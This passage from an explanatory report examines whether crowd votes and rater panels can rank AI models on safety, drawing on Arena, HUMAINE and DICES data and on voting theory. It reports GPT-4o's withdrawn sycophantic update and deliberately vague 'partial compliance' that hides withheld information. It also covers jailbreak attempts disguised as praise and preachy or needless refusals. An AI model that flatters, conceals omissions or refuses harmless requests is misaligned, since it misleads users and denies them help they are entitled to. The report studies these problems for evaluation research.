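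| Share of decided battles won | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

People, Llama and GPT-4o largely agree with one another on ordinary answers and technical refusals. They disagree on ethical refusals, which people rate lower than technical ones and both AI judges rate higher. A regression that controlled for length and for the opponent's behaviour gave the same pattern, with an ethical refusal lowering the win rate by 32 percentage points with people, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

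Pasch calls this gap "moderation bias" and suspects that it arises because developers train their models to value such refusals. The study could not test this because it had no access to that training. Pasch also declines to say whether the people or the AI judges are right, and the question can't be answered from the data because nobody checked which refusals were warranted. Even the AI judges preferred the other answer to the refusal in most decided battles. Many safety tests use AI judges for grading, but replacing Arena voters with them would raise cautious models in the ranking whether or not their caution was justified.

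### What the model does instead

Voters may object to a refusal because they didn't get what they wanted or because of how the model refused. Among ethical refusals in Arena's battles, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and a closer match to the prompt's subject went with one 1.6 points higher. Pasch concludes that models should avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives. But these are correlations, and a model may write longer refusals to requests where voters are more forgiving anyway.

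An experiment can separate the two objections better. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 answers between them, eight each. Every participant received four questions with a harmless motive to adopt and four with a malicious one. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or a person looking for jokes to use against a particular group. The answers came in five forms:

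- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offered help with a safer, related topic;
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable detail and never mentioned that it was holding anything back;
- full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they had adopted. Partial compliance came second and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The other two forms fell between partial compliance and flat refusal.

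A flat refusal and partial compliance both withhold the usable details, so more than half of the damage done by a flat refusal must come from something other than withholding them. Tone is part of the cause, since adding a reason helped even though the participant still got nothing they had asked for. But partial compliance also gives the participant something to read, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of politeness. The remaining gap between partial and full compliance comes closest to measuring dislike of the denial itself.

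The motive hardly affected the ratings. Participants judged even the ethics of an answer mainly by whether it matched what they expected the model to do. Nobody in the study rewarded a model for dangerous text, because the questions were neutrally worded and Zheng and colleagues screened every answer for harmful content. The researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

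Honesty is one of the behaviours a safety ranking should measure, so it would be a problem if partial compliance ranked highest. The study's definition of partial compliance includes being deliberately vague while appearing to cooperate. A person who asks which medicines are dangerous together and receives a bland paragraph about consulting labels may take it for the full answer. Voters who prefer this to an open refusal are rewarding the model for hiding that it withheld information.

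Zheng and colleagues found that nine models from the period seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. This ranking may help explain why models still refuse in the style that Arena's voters disliked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most models still justify refusals on ethical grounds, in a way that shifts the blame onto the user.

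Two models that withhold the same information can receive quite different votes if one refuses more tactfully. Tact is worth measuring, because a person who feels insulted may switch to a less careful model. But a score that mixes tact with caution cannot show which model would have given out harmful information.

### Votes for flattery

Approval can also favour answers that please people but are bad for them. OpenAI ran into this with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which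 took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score higher on several reward signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

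User approval misled OpenAI again when it tested the update. Before a release, the company gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons, which are much the same kind of evidence as Arena's votes. These users seemed to like the update. Most other tests looked good too, but none was designed to catch sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

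The GPT‑4o episode shows that a model can please the people who try it and still be bad enough for its maker to withdraw it within days. It doesn't prove that Arena ranks flatterers too high, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never isolated the effect of the ratings, and people rating ChatGPT know whose product they are using. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A vote in a battle is also very short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job tonight can enjoy hearing that the plan is brave and vote for that answer long before finding out whether it was good advice.

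Approval isn't always sincere, either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined prompts behind positive feedback and found that many were jailbreak attempts, in which users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful.

### Whether dangerous prompts alone would help

Arena's ordinary votes contain some information about safety. When a model refuses a plainly harmless request and loses, voters have caught a real fault, and on a prompt that test designers might not have thought of. But when a model refuses a dangerous request and loses, the vote often penalises the right behaviour. The overall score combines both kinds of vote, so a model could rank low because it is preachy, because it is careful, or because it writes dull answers.

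Keeping Arena's question but counting only the votes on dangerous prompts would probably make the ranking worse. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts prompts into a tree of topics and skills and ranks 64 models separately on each branch of Arena's data. One branch, about communication in sensitive contexts, contained many toxic requests. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked significantly higher on it than GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, because voters tended to prefer a toxic answer to a refusal. Thousands of votes on essays and travel plans dilute this effect in the full ranking, and a filter for dangerous prompts would remove those votes.

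Pasch found that voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals on flagged prompts. But even there, refusals won only one in five decided battles, so a developer who wanted a higher rank on a leaderboard based on such votes would train the model to comply.

TSArena's makers also appear to write the prompts themselves, so the voter has no personal use for the harmful answer, and the ballot asks which model handled the situation better. Some evidence suggests that changes like these matter. Movva and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, a dataset in which hired annotators compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. People choosing between two answers can therefore favour the refusal. The annotators differed from Arena's visitors in their pay, their instructions and the models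 they saw, so the comparison can't show which difference reversed the preference.

A cleaner test would show each battle to both the prompt's author and a stranger, then ask half of these pairs of voters Arena's question and the other half TSArena's. If the strangers voted for justified refusals whichever question they were asked, a safety site would mainly need to supply its own prompts. If only the wording of the question affected the votes, Arena could add a second question to its ballot, as Libra-Leaderboard did, and keep its supply of new prompts.

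## Who is judging: the DICES and HUMAINE studies of differing raters

Two people voting on the same pair of answers may disagree about which is safer. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the voter, so if these disagreements follow age, background or outlook, the ranking depends on who votes. To find out how much this matters, researchers need many judgments of the same answers by people whose backgrounds they know. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues presented the founding dataset of this kind, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in *DICES Dataset* (2023).

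### A hundred judges for each conversation

Most labelling projects have three to five people rate each item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. Aroyo and colleagues collected at least 60 ratings for each of 1,340 conversations. In each conversation, a person spent up to five turns trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and the raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

In the larger part of the dataset, 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, each judged some of the 990 conversations. In the smaller part, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 of them for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half of the 104 belonged to Generation Z, the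 youngest of three age groups.

Raters in the smaller part of DICES answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the reply count as unsafe, whether it promoted a brand or helped someone commit violence. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A trust-and-safety expert also labelled these 350 replies, and five others checked the labels. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the replies. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters at the company, so they may have been applying rules that meant little to anyone else. They may also have seen dangers that most raters missed.

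### Traits alone and in combination

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which someone suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The gaps between women and men (61% and 55%) and between the oldest and youngest groups (67% and 55%) were smaller.

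An example chosen for its contrast cannot show what is typical. Simple averages over the whole dataset could also mislead, because one strict rater contributes hundreds of ratings and some conversations are much worse than others. Homan and colleagues therefore combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 101,286 ratings, and fitted a multilevel model. The model estimates how strict each rater is and how severe each conversation is, and then how much gender, ethnicity, age and education add to the explanation of the ratings.

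Ethnicity had no clear effect by itself. Gender probably had some effect, but the chance of a large one was only 38% under the model. The two mattered more in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a reply unsafe, while East Asian women had about 54% lower odds of doing so than White men. Comparing all women with all men would largely hide both differences.

Age had the strongest effect of any single trait, but its direction is inconsistent within the preprint. According to the results section, each step to an older age group went with 35% fewer "safe" ratings. According to the discussion, younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe". The effect of country is also unclear because the models have no term for it. They include a term for South Asian ethnicity, but many South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so the estimate mixes ethnicity with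 place.

Some of the most striking results depend on very few people, such as the study's ten Indigenous raters. By the model's estimate, Indigenous raters called 20% of benign conversations unsafe and 53% of extreme ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 points for White raters.

Combining traits also adds little to the model's predictions of ratings. Traits and the phase of data collection together explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings when Homan and colleagues treated each trait separately, and 29.7% when they allowed combinations with ethnicity. When they also included each rater's strictness and each conversation's severity, both versions explained 60.4%. A model that used only the identity of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8%.

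Two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can therefore give very different ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) supports this, because demographic traits only weakly predicted the ratings in DICES, where agreement was low (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In a separate dataset on toxic comments, agreement was about as low (0.27), but demographic traits, especially age, predicted the ratings strongly. A demographically balanced panel may thus capture more of the disagreement about toxic comments than about safety in general.

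### What raters disagree about

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small panels judging AI-generated images to test when changing the raters changes the verdict. Each of 100 simulations drew five raters from one demographic group and a second panel of five from everyone else, then averaged each panel's scores into a verdict. White panels missed 17 cases of bias that non-White panels flagged. South Asian and Black panels flagged violent images that others passed. Age made no large difference for violent or explicit images, but Generation Z raters caught more bias than older raters.

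*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* drew on 630 raters and found group differences for images that were distinct from those already known for text. A site therefore could not measure how its voters differ on one kind of content and apply the same correction to all other kinds.

Raters also answer differently depending on whose safety they have in mind. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and the gap was larger among White raters than among non-White raters. Women gave higher scores than men on both questions. TSArena voters choose which model handled the situation better, but the ballot doesn't specify for whom, so they may have different people's safety in mind.

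Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used DICES to find out why raters disagree. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the user asked for advice or the chatbot changed the subject. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert's labels.

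Some raters misread the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply. They marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the chatbot had replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The expert labelled these replies safe, but the instructions allowed either judgement.

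Groups of raters also differed on such cases. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot steered the conversation towards Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Raters with a college education objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but those with less education did not.

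The analysis used all 43,050 ratings in the smaller part of DICES, including those from the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some of the misreadings may come from people who made little effort. Reacting to the prompt instead of the response would also do less damage in a battle, because both models answer the same prompt and the voter has no reason to favour either one. But a voter who dislikes changes of subject will keep voting against any model that often changes the subject.

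Not every study finds differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a range of situations, with ten raters per situation. All the demographic groups recorded favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. The situations tested general dispositions rather than harm, so the result does not contradict DICES, but it suggests that demographic differences depend on what raters are asked.

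### What more votes can and cannot fix

Suppose 70% of people prefer model A to model B, but 40% of voters click at random. A's expected share of the vote is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The random clicks cut A's lead from 147 rating points to 85 but don't reverse it. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that A is ahead. With 10,000 votes it is about 1 point, which leaves almost no doubt.

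Careless votes are hard to remove individually because, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out, they often look the same as votes between two answers that are hard to tell apart. These votes have little effect on most of a ranking, but they can change the order at the top when the leading models are close.

Now suppose everyone votes carefully, but the voters fall into two groups. In the first, 70% think A is safer. In the second, 70% think B is. If the first group casts a share g of the votes, A's expected share of all votes is 30% + 40% × g.

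| Votes from the first group | A's expected share | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | A, by 147 points |
| 75% | 60% | A, by 70 points |
| 60% | 54% | A, by 28 points |
| 50% | 50% | neither |
| 40% | 46% | B, by 28 points |
| 25% | 40% | B, by 70 points |
| 0% | 30% | B, by 147 points |

The winner depends only on which group has more voters. If two sites each collected 10,000 votes, one with 60% of its voters from the first group and the other with 40%, they would name different winners, each with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Another million votes from the same two crowds would shrink the margins of error without changing either winner.

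A third possibility is that most voters make the same mistake. If each of the 104 DICES raters had independently matched the expert 60% of the time on every conversation, their majority would have matched the expert about 98% of the time. It matched on only 66% of conversations, and nearly all the mismatches went the same way. Random slips cannot explain either result. Either the raters had a different standard from the expert's or many of them overlooked the same things, and in both cases more raters of the same kind would produce the same result.

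The three are hard to separate in practice. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably distinguish sincere disagreement from error, a badly designed task or poor test items. A site that records only the winning answer has even less information for telling them apart. Oesterling and colleagues needed hundreds of ratings from each person to work out their rules.

Raters can disagree about safety without changing a ranking. Some people are stricter than others with every model, but this cancels out in a pairwise vote because the voter is equally strict with both answers. Only disagreement about which answer is worse can change the order. We cannot tell from DICES how common that is when people compare models, because one chatbot wrote all its replies.

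### Arena's voters

Arena's public records contain very little information about its voters. LMSYS reported in 2024 that 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. It guessed, without a survey, that most voters were hobbyists and researchers.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of the voters. It examines a public log of about 1.8 million battles from April 2023 to August 2024. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language, some features of the prompt and answers, and a scrambled identifier based on the voter's network address. The log does not list voters' age, gender, ethnicity or country. It contains 491,867 identifiers, but everyone in an office can share one identifier, and one person can have several.

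A small minority of voters had a large influence. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed. Chen and colleagues could follow only 6% of identifiers for a month or longer, but those cast 29% of the votes. So a small group of people voted regularly, even though Arena's early average was fewer than three votes per person.

The voters also changed over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. Individual voters grew harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Chen and colleagues found that neither harder prompts nor changes to the site explained this.

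However, the ranking hardly changed. The stronger model's share of decided votes declined in the sparse data of the first months, but showed no trend in 2024, when voters cast most of these votes. This is good evidence that the method is reliable, because a crowd that became much harder to please still preferred the same models. It is also a large-scale example of strictness cancelling out when voters compare two models.

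The rise in harshness is more of a problem for judging safety. "Both are bad" is the only option on Arena's ballot for voters who think neither answer is good enough. If its meaning shifts from month to month, a site cannot use it to say that a model has become acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues show that a site could correct for the drift by having voters keep judging a fixed set of old models, since the change affected nearly all models alike.

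The French government's voting site draws a similar crowd. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's users choose to take part and tend to already be interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. The paper adds that visitors may type short prompts to test the models instead of doing real tasks. Neither site can correct for the make-up of its crowd unless it asks voters who they are.

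### HUMAINE: recruiting the voters

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE that asks raters for demographic information. Prolific's *Leaderboards* describes it as a ranking of 27 models by more than 20,000 participants, with separate results for 22 demographic groups. The underlying paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), covers 28 models and 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each demographic group combines country with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

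A participant picks a topic and sends at least three messages, each of which goes to two unnamed models at once. The participant then chooses the better model, or a tie, overall and on four particular qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flows, and "trust, ethics and safety". An AI model checks for lazy or repetitive messages and warns the participant. Participants are removed after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

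HUMAINE's statistical model changes the Bradley–Terry formula in two ways. It gives ties a probability of their own, following a method published by Davidson in 1970, and it lets each model's score vary with the voter's traits. Write θᵢ for model i's general score on one of the questions, and uᵢ for the sum of three adjustments, one each for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. Model i's advantage over model j with that voter is

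η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

The division by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The three possible outcomes then have the probabilities

P(i wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(j wins) = e^−η / Z,  where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. Two equal models tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to ν ≈ 0.2 and a rate of 65% to ν ≈ 3.7. Each question has one ν for all models, although Ameli and colleagues found in Arena's data that the tendency to tie varies between models.

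"Hierarchical" refers to how the model estimates the adjustments. A group with few votes could easily seem to have unusual tastes by chance, so the model uses all the data to estimate how much groups defined by a given trait tend to differ, and pulls weakly supported adjustments towards zero. If age groups differ a lot and ethnic groups hardly at all, it allows large adjustments for age and small ones for ethnicity.

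The last step is to reweight the results to the population by averaging each adjustment using census shares instead of participant shares. In the two-group example, if the first group makes up 35% of the population, A's share becomes 30% + 40% × 0.35 = 44%, and B wins regardless of the mix of participants. This solves the problem in the table if the study recorded the groups that matter and the participants from each group resemble its other members. People over 55 who do paid online studies, for example, may not be typical of their age group.

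### What divides HUMAINE's participants

Age divided participants most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

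Some of this movement is probably chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could easily swap places. But chance should affect the ethnic and political rankings as well, so the extra movement between age groups is likely to be real. This suggests that a site with mostly young voters could rank a different model first than a site with a broader public would. A site can publish a separate ranking for each group, as Prolific does.

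HUMAINE's formula adds up the effects of separate traits, so it would miss a pattern like the one Homan and colleagues found among South Asian and East Asian women. It also has no adjustment for gender. Petrova and colleagues checked for combined effects on how often people called a tie. Combinations of traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The largest figure, for politics and ethnicity in Britain, relied partly on very small groups, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who provided 26 observations.

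### When most safety votes are ties

In HUMAINE, participants usually picked an overall winner, calling a tie only 10% of the time, but they called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety.

With so many ties, a ranking requires many more comparisons. Distinguishing a 55% share of decided votes from an even split takes about 380 decided votes, which requires roughly 430 comparisons at a tie rate of 10% and 1,100 at 65%. HUMAINE gathered about 24,000 comparisons, or some 1,700 per model. About 1,540 of these would be decided on the overall question, but only 600 on safety, or 22 against each opponent if spread evenly.

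Ties also bring the scores closer together. HUMAINE reports the points a model could expect from one match against each of its 27 opponents, with half a point for a tie. The average score is 13.5. A model that won 60% of decided votes against every opponent would score 15.9 at a 10% tie rate but 14.4 at 65%. A reader could take the smaller gap to mean that the models are about equally safe.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the ties occur either because the models have become similar in safety or because people cannot judge safety well in this kind of conversation. They lean towards the second explanation, because open conversations rarely bring out behaviour relevant to safety. Over 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included sport, cooking and technology. Comparing two models' recipes doesn't show a rater how either model would respond to a request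 for a poison.

DICES offers some support for this view. Its conversations were deliberately provocative, and raters answered "unsure" only 6% of the time. But the raters judged single replies, and two plainly safe replies can still tie in a comparison. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* also gave many pairs of answers equal harmlessness scores, so expertise doesn't eliminate ties. A fairer test would give HUMAINE's participants dangerous prompts and measure how far the tie rate fell. Petrova and colleagues recommend similar comparisons, built around sensitive topics and high-stakes advice.

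Participants who did pick a safer model may have picked it only because they liked it overall. In the pilot study that produced HUMAINE's questions, 514 Americans rated six models on 30 qualities. Their ratings for trust and safety formed a fairly distinct group but still correlated with their ratings for general performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five of HUMAINE's questions. But Magistral Medium ranked second for conversational flow and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety, so participants were not simply repeating their overall preference.

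The half-win rule gives the same score whether both answers were safe, both were dangerous, or the conversation tested neither model. A safety ballot could offer "both safe", "both unsafe" and "can't tell" as separate answers. The first two would provide information about the models, and the third would show that the site should choose better prompts.

### Representation and validity

In open voting, the result depends on which groups turn up. A stratified panel of raters with known traits fixes this and also shows where groups disagree. For questions of manner, where public opinion is a reasonable authority, that may be most of what a ranking needs.

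For harm it is not enough, because the people who recognise a danger may be a minority. The "lynching tree" reply shows what reweighting can do. In the DICES panel, which had nearly as many Black raters as White ones, 59% called it unsafe. Applying each group's rate to a population that is 60% White and 12% Black, roughly that of the United States, brings the figure down to about 48%. The representative panel would no longer have a majority for "unsafe", and the change would come from giving less weight to the group with most reason to recognise the threat. (These rates come from about two dozen people in each group, so the exact figure means little.)

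Oesterling and colleagues found the same effect across DICES. Most demographic groups had rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe, and a majority vote would discard those rules. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects minorities, but their method only allows rules that count against a reply's safety. A model ranked this way could lose points whenever one group objected to a harmless answer, so the surest way to protect its ranking would be to refuse more often.

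Representation also doesn't help with dangers that hardly any layperson can see. If most people in every group overlook a missing warning about alcohol withdrawal, a perfectly weighted panel will overlook it too. Prolific addresses this in a separate health evaluation, in which practising clinicians check the advice that the public has judged. It also publishes an alignment leaderboard based on 904 multi-turn scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation and other behaviour under pressure, so testing these qualities doesn't depend on what HUMAINE's participants choose to talk about.

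## Can safety judgments be put in one order?

Votes can fit one ranking even when people disagree about which model is safer. With two models, the majority decides the order. With three or more, most voters may judge A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, so no single order matches all three majorities. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this if the majorities reflect voters' actual views rather than chance.

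### Three levels of consistency

Suppose most voters prefer A to B, and most prefer B to C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that most voters also prefer A to C, by any margin. If this fails, no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity, as Ameli and colleagues define it, requires A's share of the vote against C to be at least as large as both A's share against B and B's share against C. If A wins 70% against B, and B wins 60% against C, then A must win at least 70% against C.

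The Bradley–Terry model requires more than either. Under its formula, the odds that A beats B are e^(s_A − s_B). Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the scores cancel:

e^(s_A − s_B) × e^(s_B − s_C) × e^(s_C − s_A) = e^0 = 1

For any three models A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must therefore multiply to 1, so any two of the win rates determine the third. In each row of this table, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

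| A's share against C | Product of the odds | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.0 | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | 1.8 | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | 3.6 | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | 8.2 | fails | fails | fails |

Using a different formula would not relax the conditions much. Fang and colleagues note that strong transitivity holds in a family of models where the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores.

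A divided crowd can violate the Bradley–Terry condition without any cycle. Suppose three quarters of voters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 94% of the time, while the remaining quarter have the opposite preferences at the same rates. Each group's votes fit the formula. Combined, the voters prefer A to B and B to C 65% of the time, from which the formula predicts that they prefer A to C 78% of the time, but they do so only 72% of the time.

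*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that predictions from lopsided results are also sensitive to small changes in those results. If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, the formula gives A a 67% chance of beating B. That chance falls to 50% if A beats C 98% of the time, and rises to 95% if A beats C 99.9% of the time. Safety votes could be this lopsided when one model refuses to explain how to build a bomb and the other explains it. A few careless votes could then change the prediction for two models that were never compared directly.

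### Three groups in a cycle

Let A be a cautious model, B a balanced one and C a permissive one, with three equal groups of voters:

| Share of voters | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A > B > C | A | B | A |
| One third | B > C > A | B | B | C |
| One third | C > A > B | A | C | C |
| All voters | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

The odds around the loop multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If each pair has equally many votes, every model wins half of its battles, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in each pair. With enough votes, the confidence intervals would be very narrow. A reader would conclude that voters see no difference in safety between the models, although every voter has a definite ranking and every pair has a two-thirds majority. A crowd clicking at random would produce the same scores,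 and only the win rates for each pair would distinguish it from this one.

The cycle depends on the voters who rank C > A > B. They like the permissive model best but prefer the cautious one to the balanced one. This ranking is unusual but not absurd, because someone who dislikes vague answers that hide what they leave out might want either the full answer or an open refusal. If these voters ranked the balanced model second instead, B would beat both of the others and the cycle would disappear. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities don't cycle when all voters place the options on the same line and prefer those closer to their own ideal. A cycle over safety therefore requires at least some voters to care about more than where a model falls between cautious and permissive.

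The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single score per AI answer can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, and that cycles can arise under mild assumptions. If a large electorate ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 9% of the time, and more often with more options. Real voters share many opinions, which makes cycles rarer.

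In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and showed that none can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces an order whatever the voters' rankings are;
- it ranks A above B whenever every voter does;
- its order for A and B depends only on how voters rank those two;
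- no single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting on each pair fails to produce an order when there is a cycle. Bradley–Terry always produces one, but its order for A and B can depend on how each of them does against C. Arrow's theorem assumes honest votes. (Another result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns dishonest ones.)

### One person in a cycle

The same table can describe one person who judges answers by three criteria, such as avoiding harm, being useful, and being open about what the answer leaves out. If each criterion ranks the models as one of the groups did, and the person always picks the model that is ahead on two of the three, they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

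The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated another way this can happen in 1969. He offered people choices between gambles whose prizes rose in small steps from $4.00 to $5.00 while the chance of winning fell from 11 in 24 to 7 in 24. Some participants repeatedly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the difference in chances was hard to notice, but chose the better chance when comparing the two extremes, where the difference was obvious. Tversky had selected most of the participants for this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment showed that people's preferences can form a cycle but didn't measure how common this is.

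A voter's safety judgments could also form a cycle. Suppose the voter compares a series of answers about drug doses, each slightly friendlier and slightly more revealing than the last. The voter might prefer the friendlier answer in every comparison between neighbours, but still prefer the first, most careful answer to the last, most revealing one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains that cycles in people's preferences between AI answers arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

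Safety judgments seem to involve several criteria, and an answer can do better on one than on another. For each safety criterion in *Preferred, Not Safer*, the answer that clinicians preferred scored no higher than the other in 39% to 46% of comparisons. But it failed to score higher on any criterion in only 19.8% of comparisons. So the preferred answer was often ahead on one criterion and level or behind on another. This makes cycles possible, but it doesn't show that any occurred.

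### Cycles in Arena's votes

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) checked several sets of Arena win rates against these conditions. Weak transitivity held among five text models and among the models that answer by searching the web, but strong transitivity failed in both groups. Weak transitivity also failed among models that interpret images, where most voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cycles also appeared among eight image generators and, in an older set of chatbot votes, among three small models.

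These are raw win rates, and chance alone produces many cycles. If three models are equally good, each pair's majority is a coin toss, and two of the eight combinations are cycles, so the trio will appear to cycle one time in four. Eight models form 56 trios, and a few closely matched ones are enough to make a cycle likely. The image generators' cycle consisted of majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Telling a 52% share from an even split takes about 2,400 votes, and a 51% share takes about 9,600. Even if the cycle was real, the three odds multiplied to only 1.2, so equal scores for the three models would be nearly right.

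The top of each ranking was more orderly, because in every set one model beat each of the others, as GPT-4 did in the older chatbot votes. Cycles further down are therefore tolerable if a site's main purpose is to name a winner.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) took every trio in which model i beat j and j beat k by a majority, and checked whether the final ranking put them in that order. Bradley–Terry did so for 77.29% of these trios in Arena data and 56.67% in a second, more controlled dataset. Elo did so for 68.24% and 52.5%. The 23% of Arena trios that Bradley–Terry misordered are not all cycles. A ranking can also reverse a narrow majority between two models because of their results against others, and Arena has few votes on some pairs.

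Pooling votes can hide large differences between groups of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups picked at random, weighted by size, favoured opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. The split was usually between English and other languages. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Claude Opus 4 Thinking in languages other than English, although Claude was the stronger model overall. Demographic groups also judge safety differently, so pooled safety votes could combine conflicting rankings in the same way.

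### Cycles among AI judges

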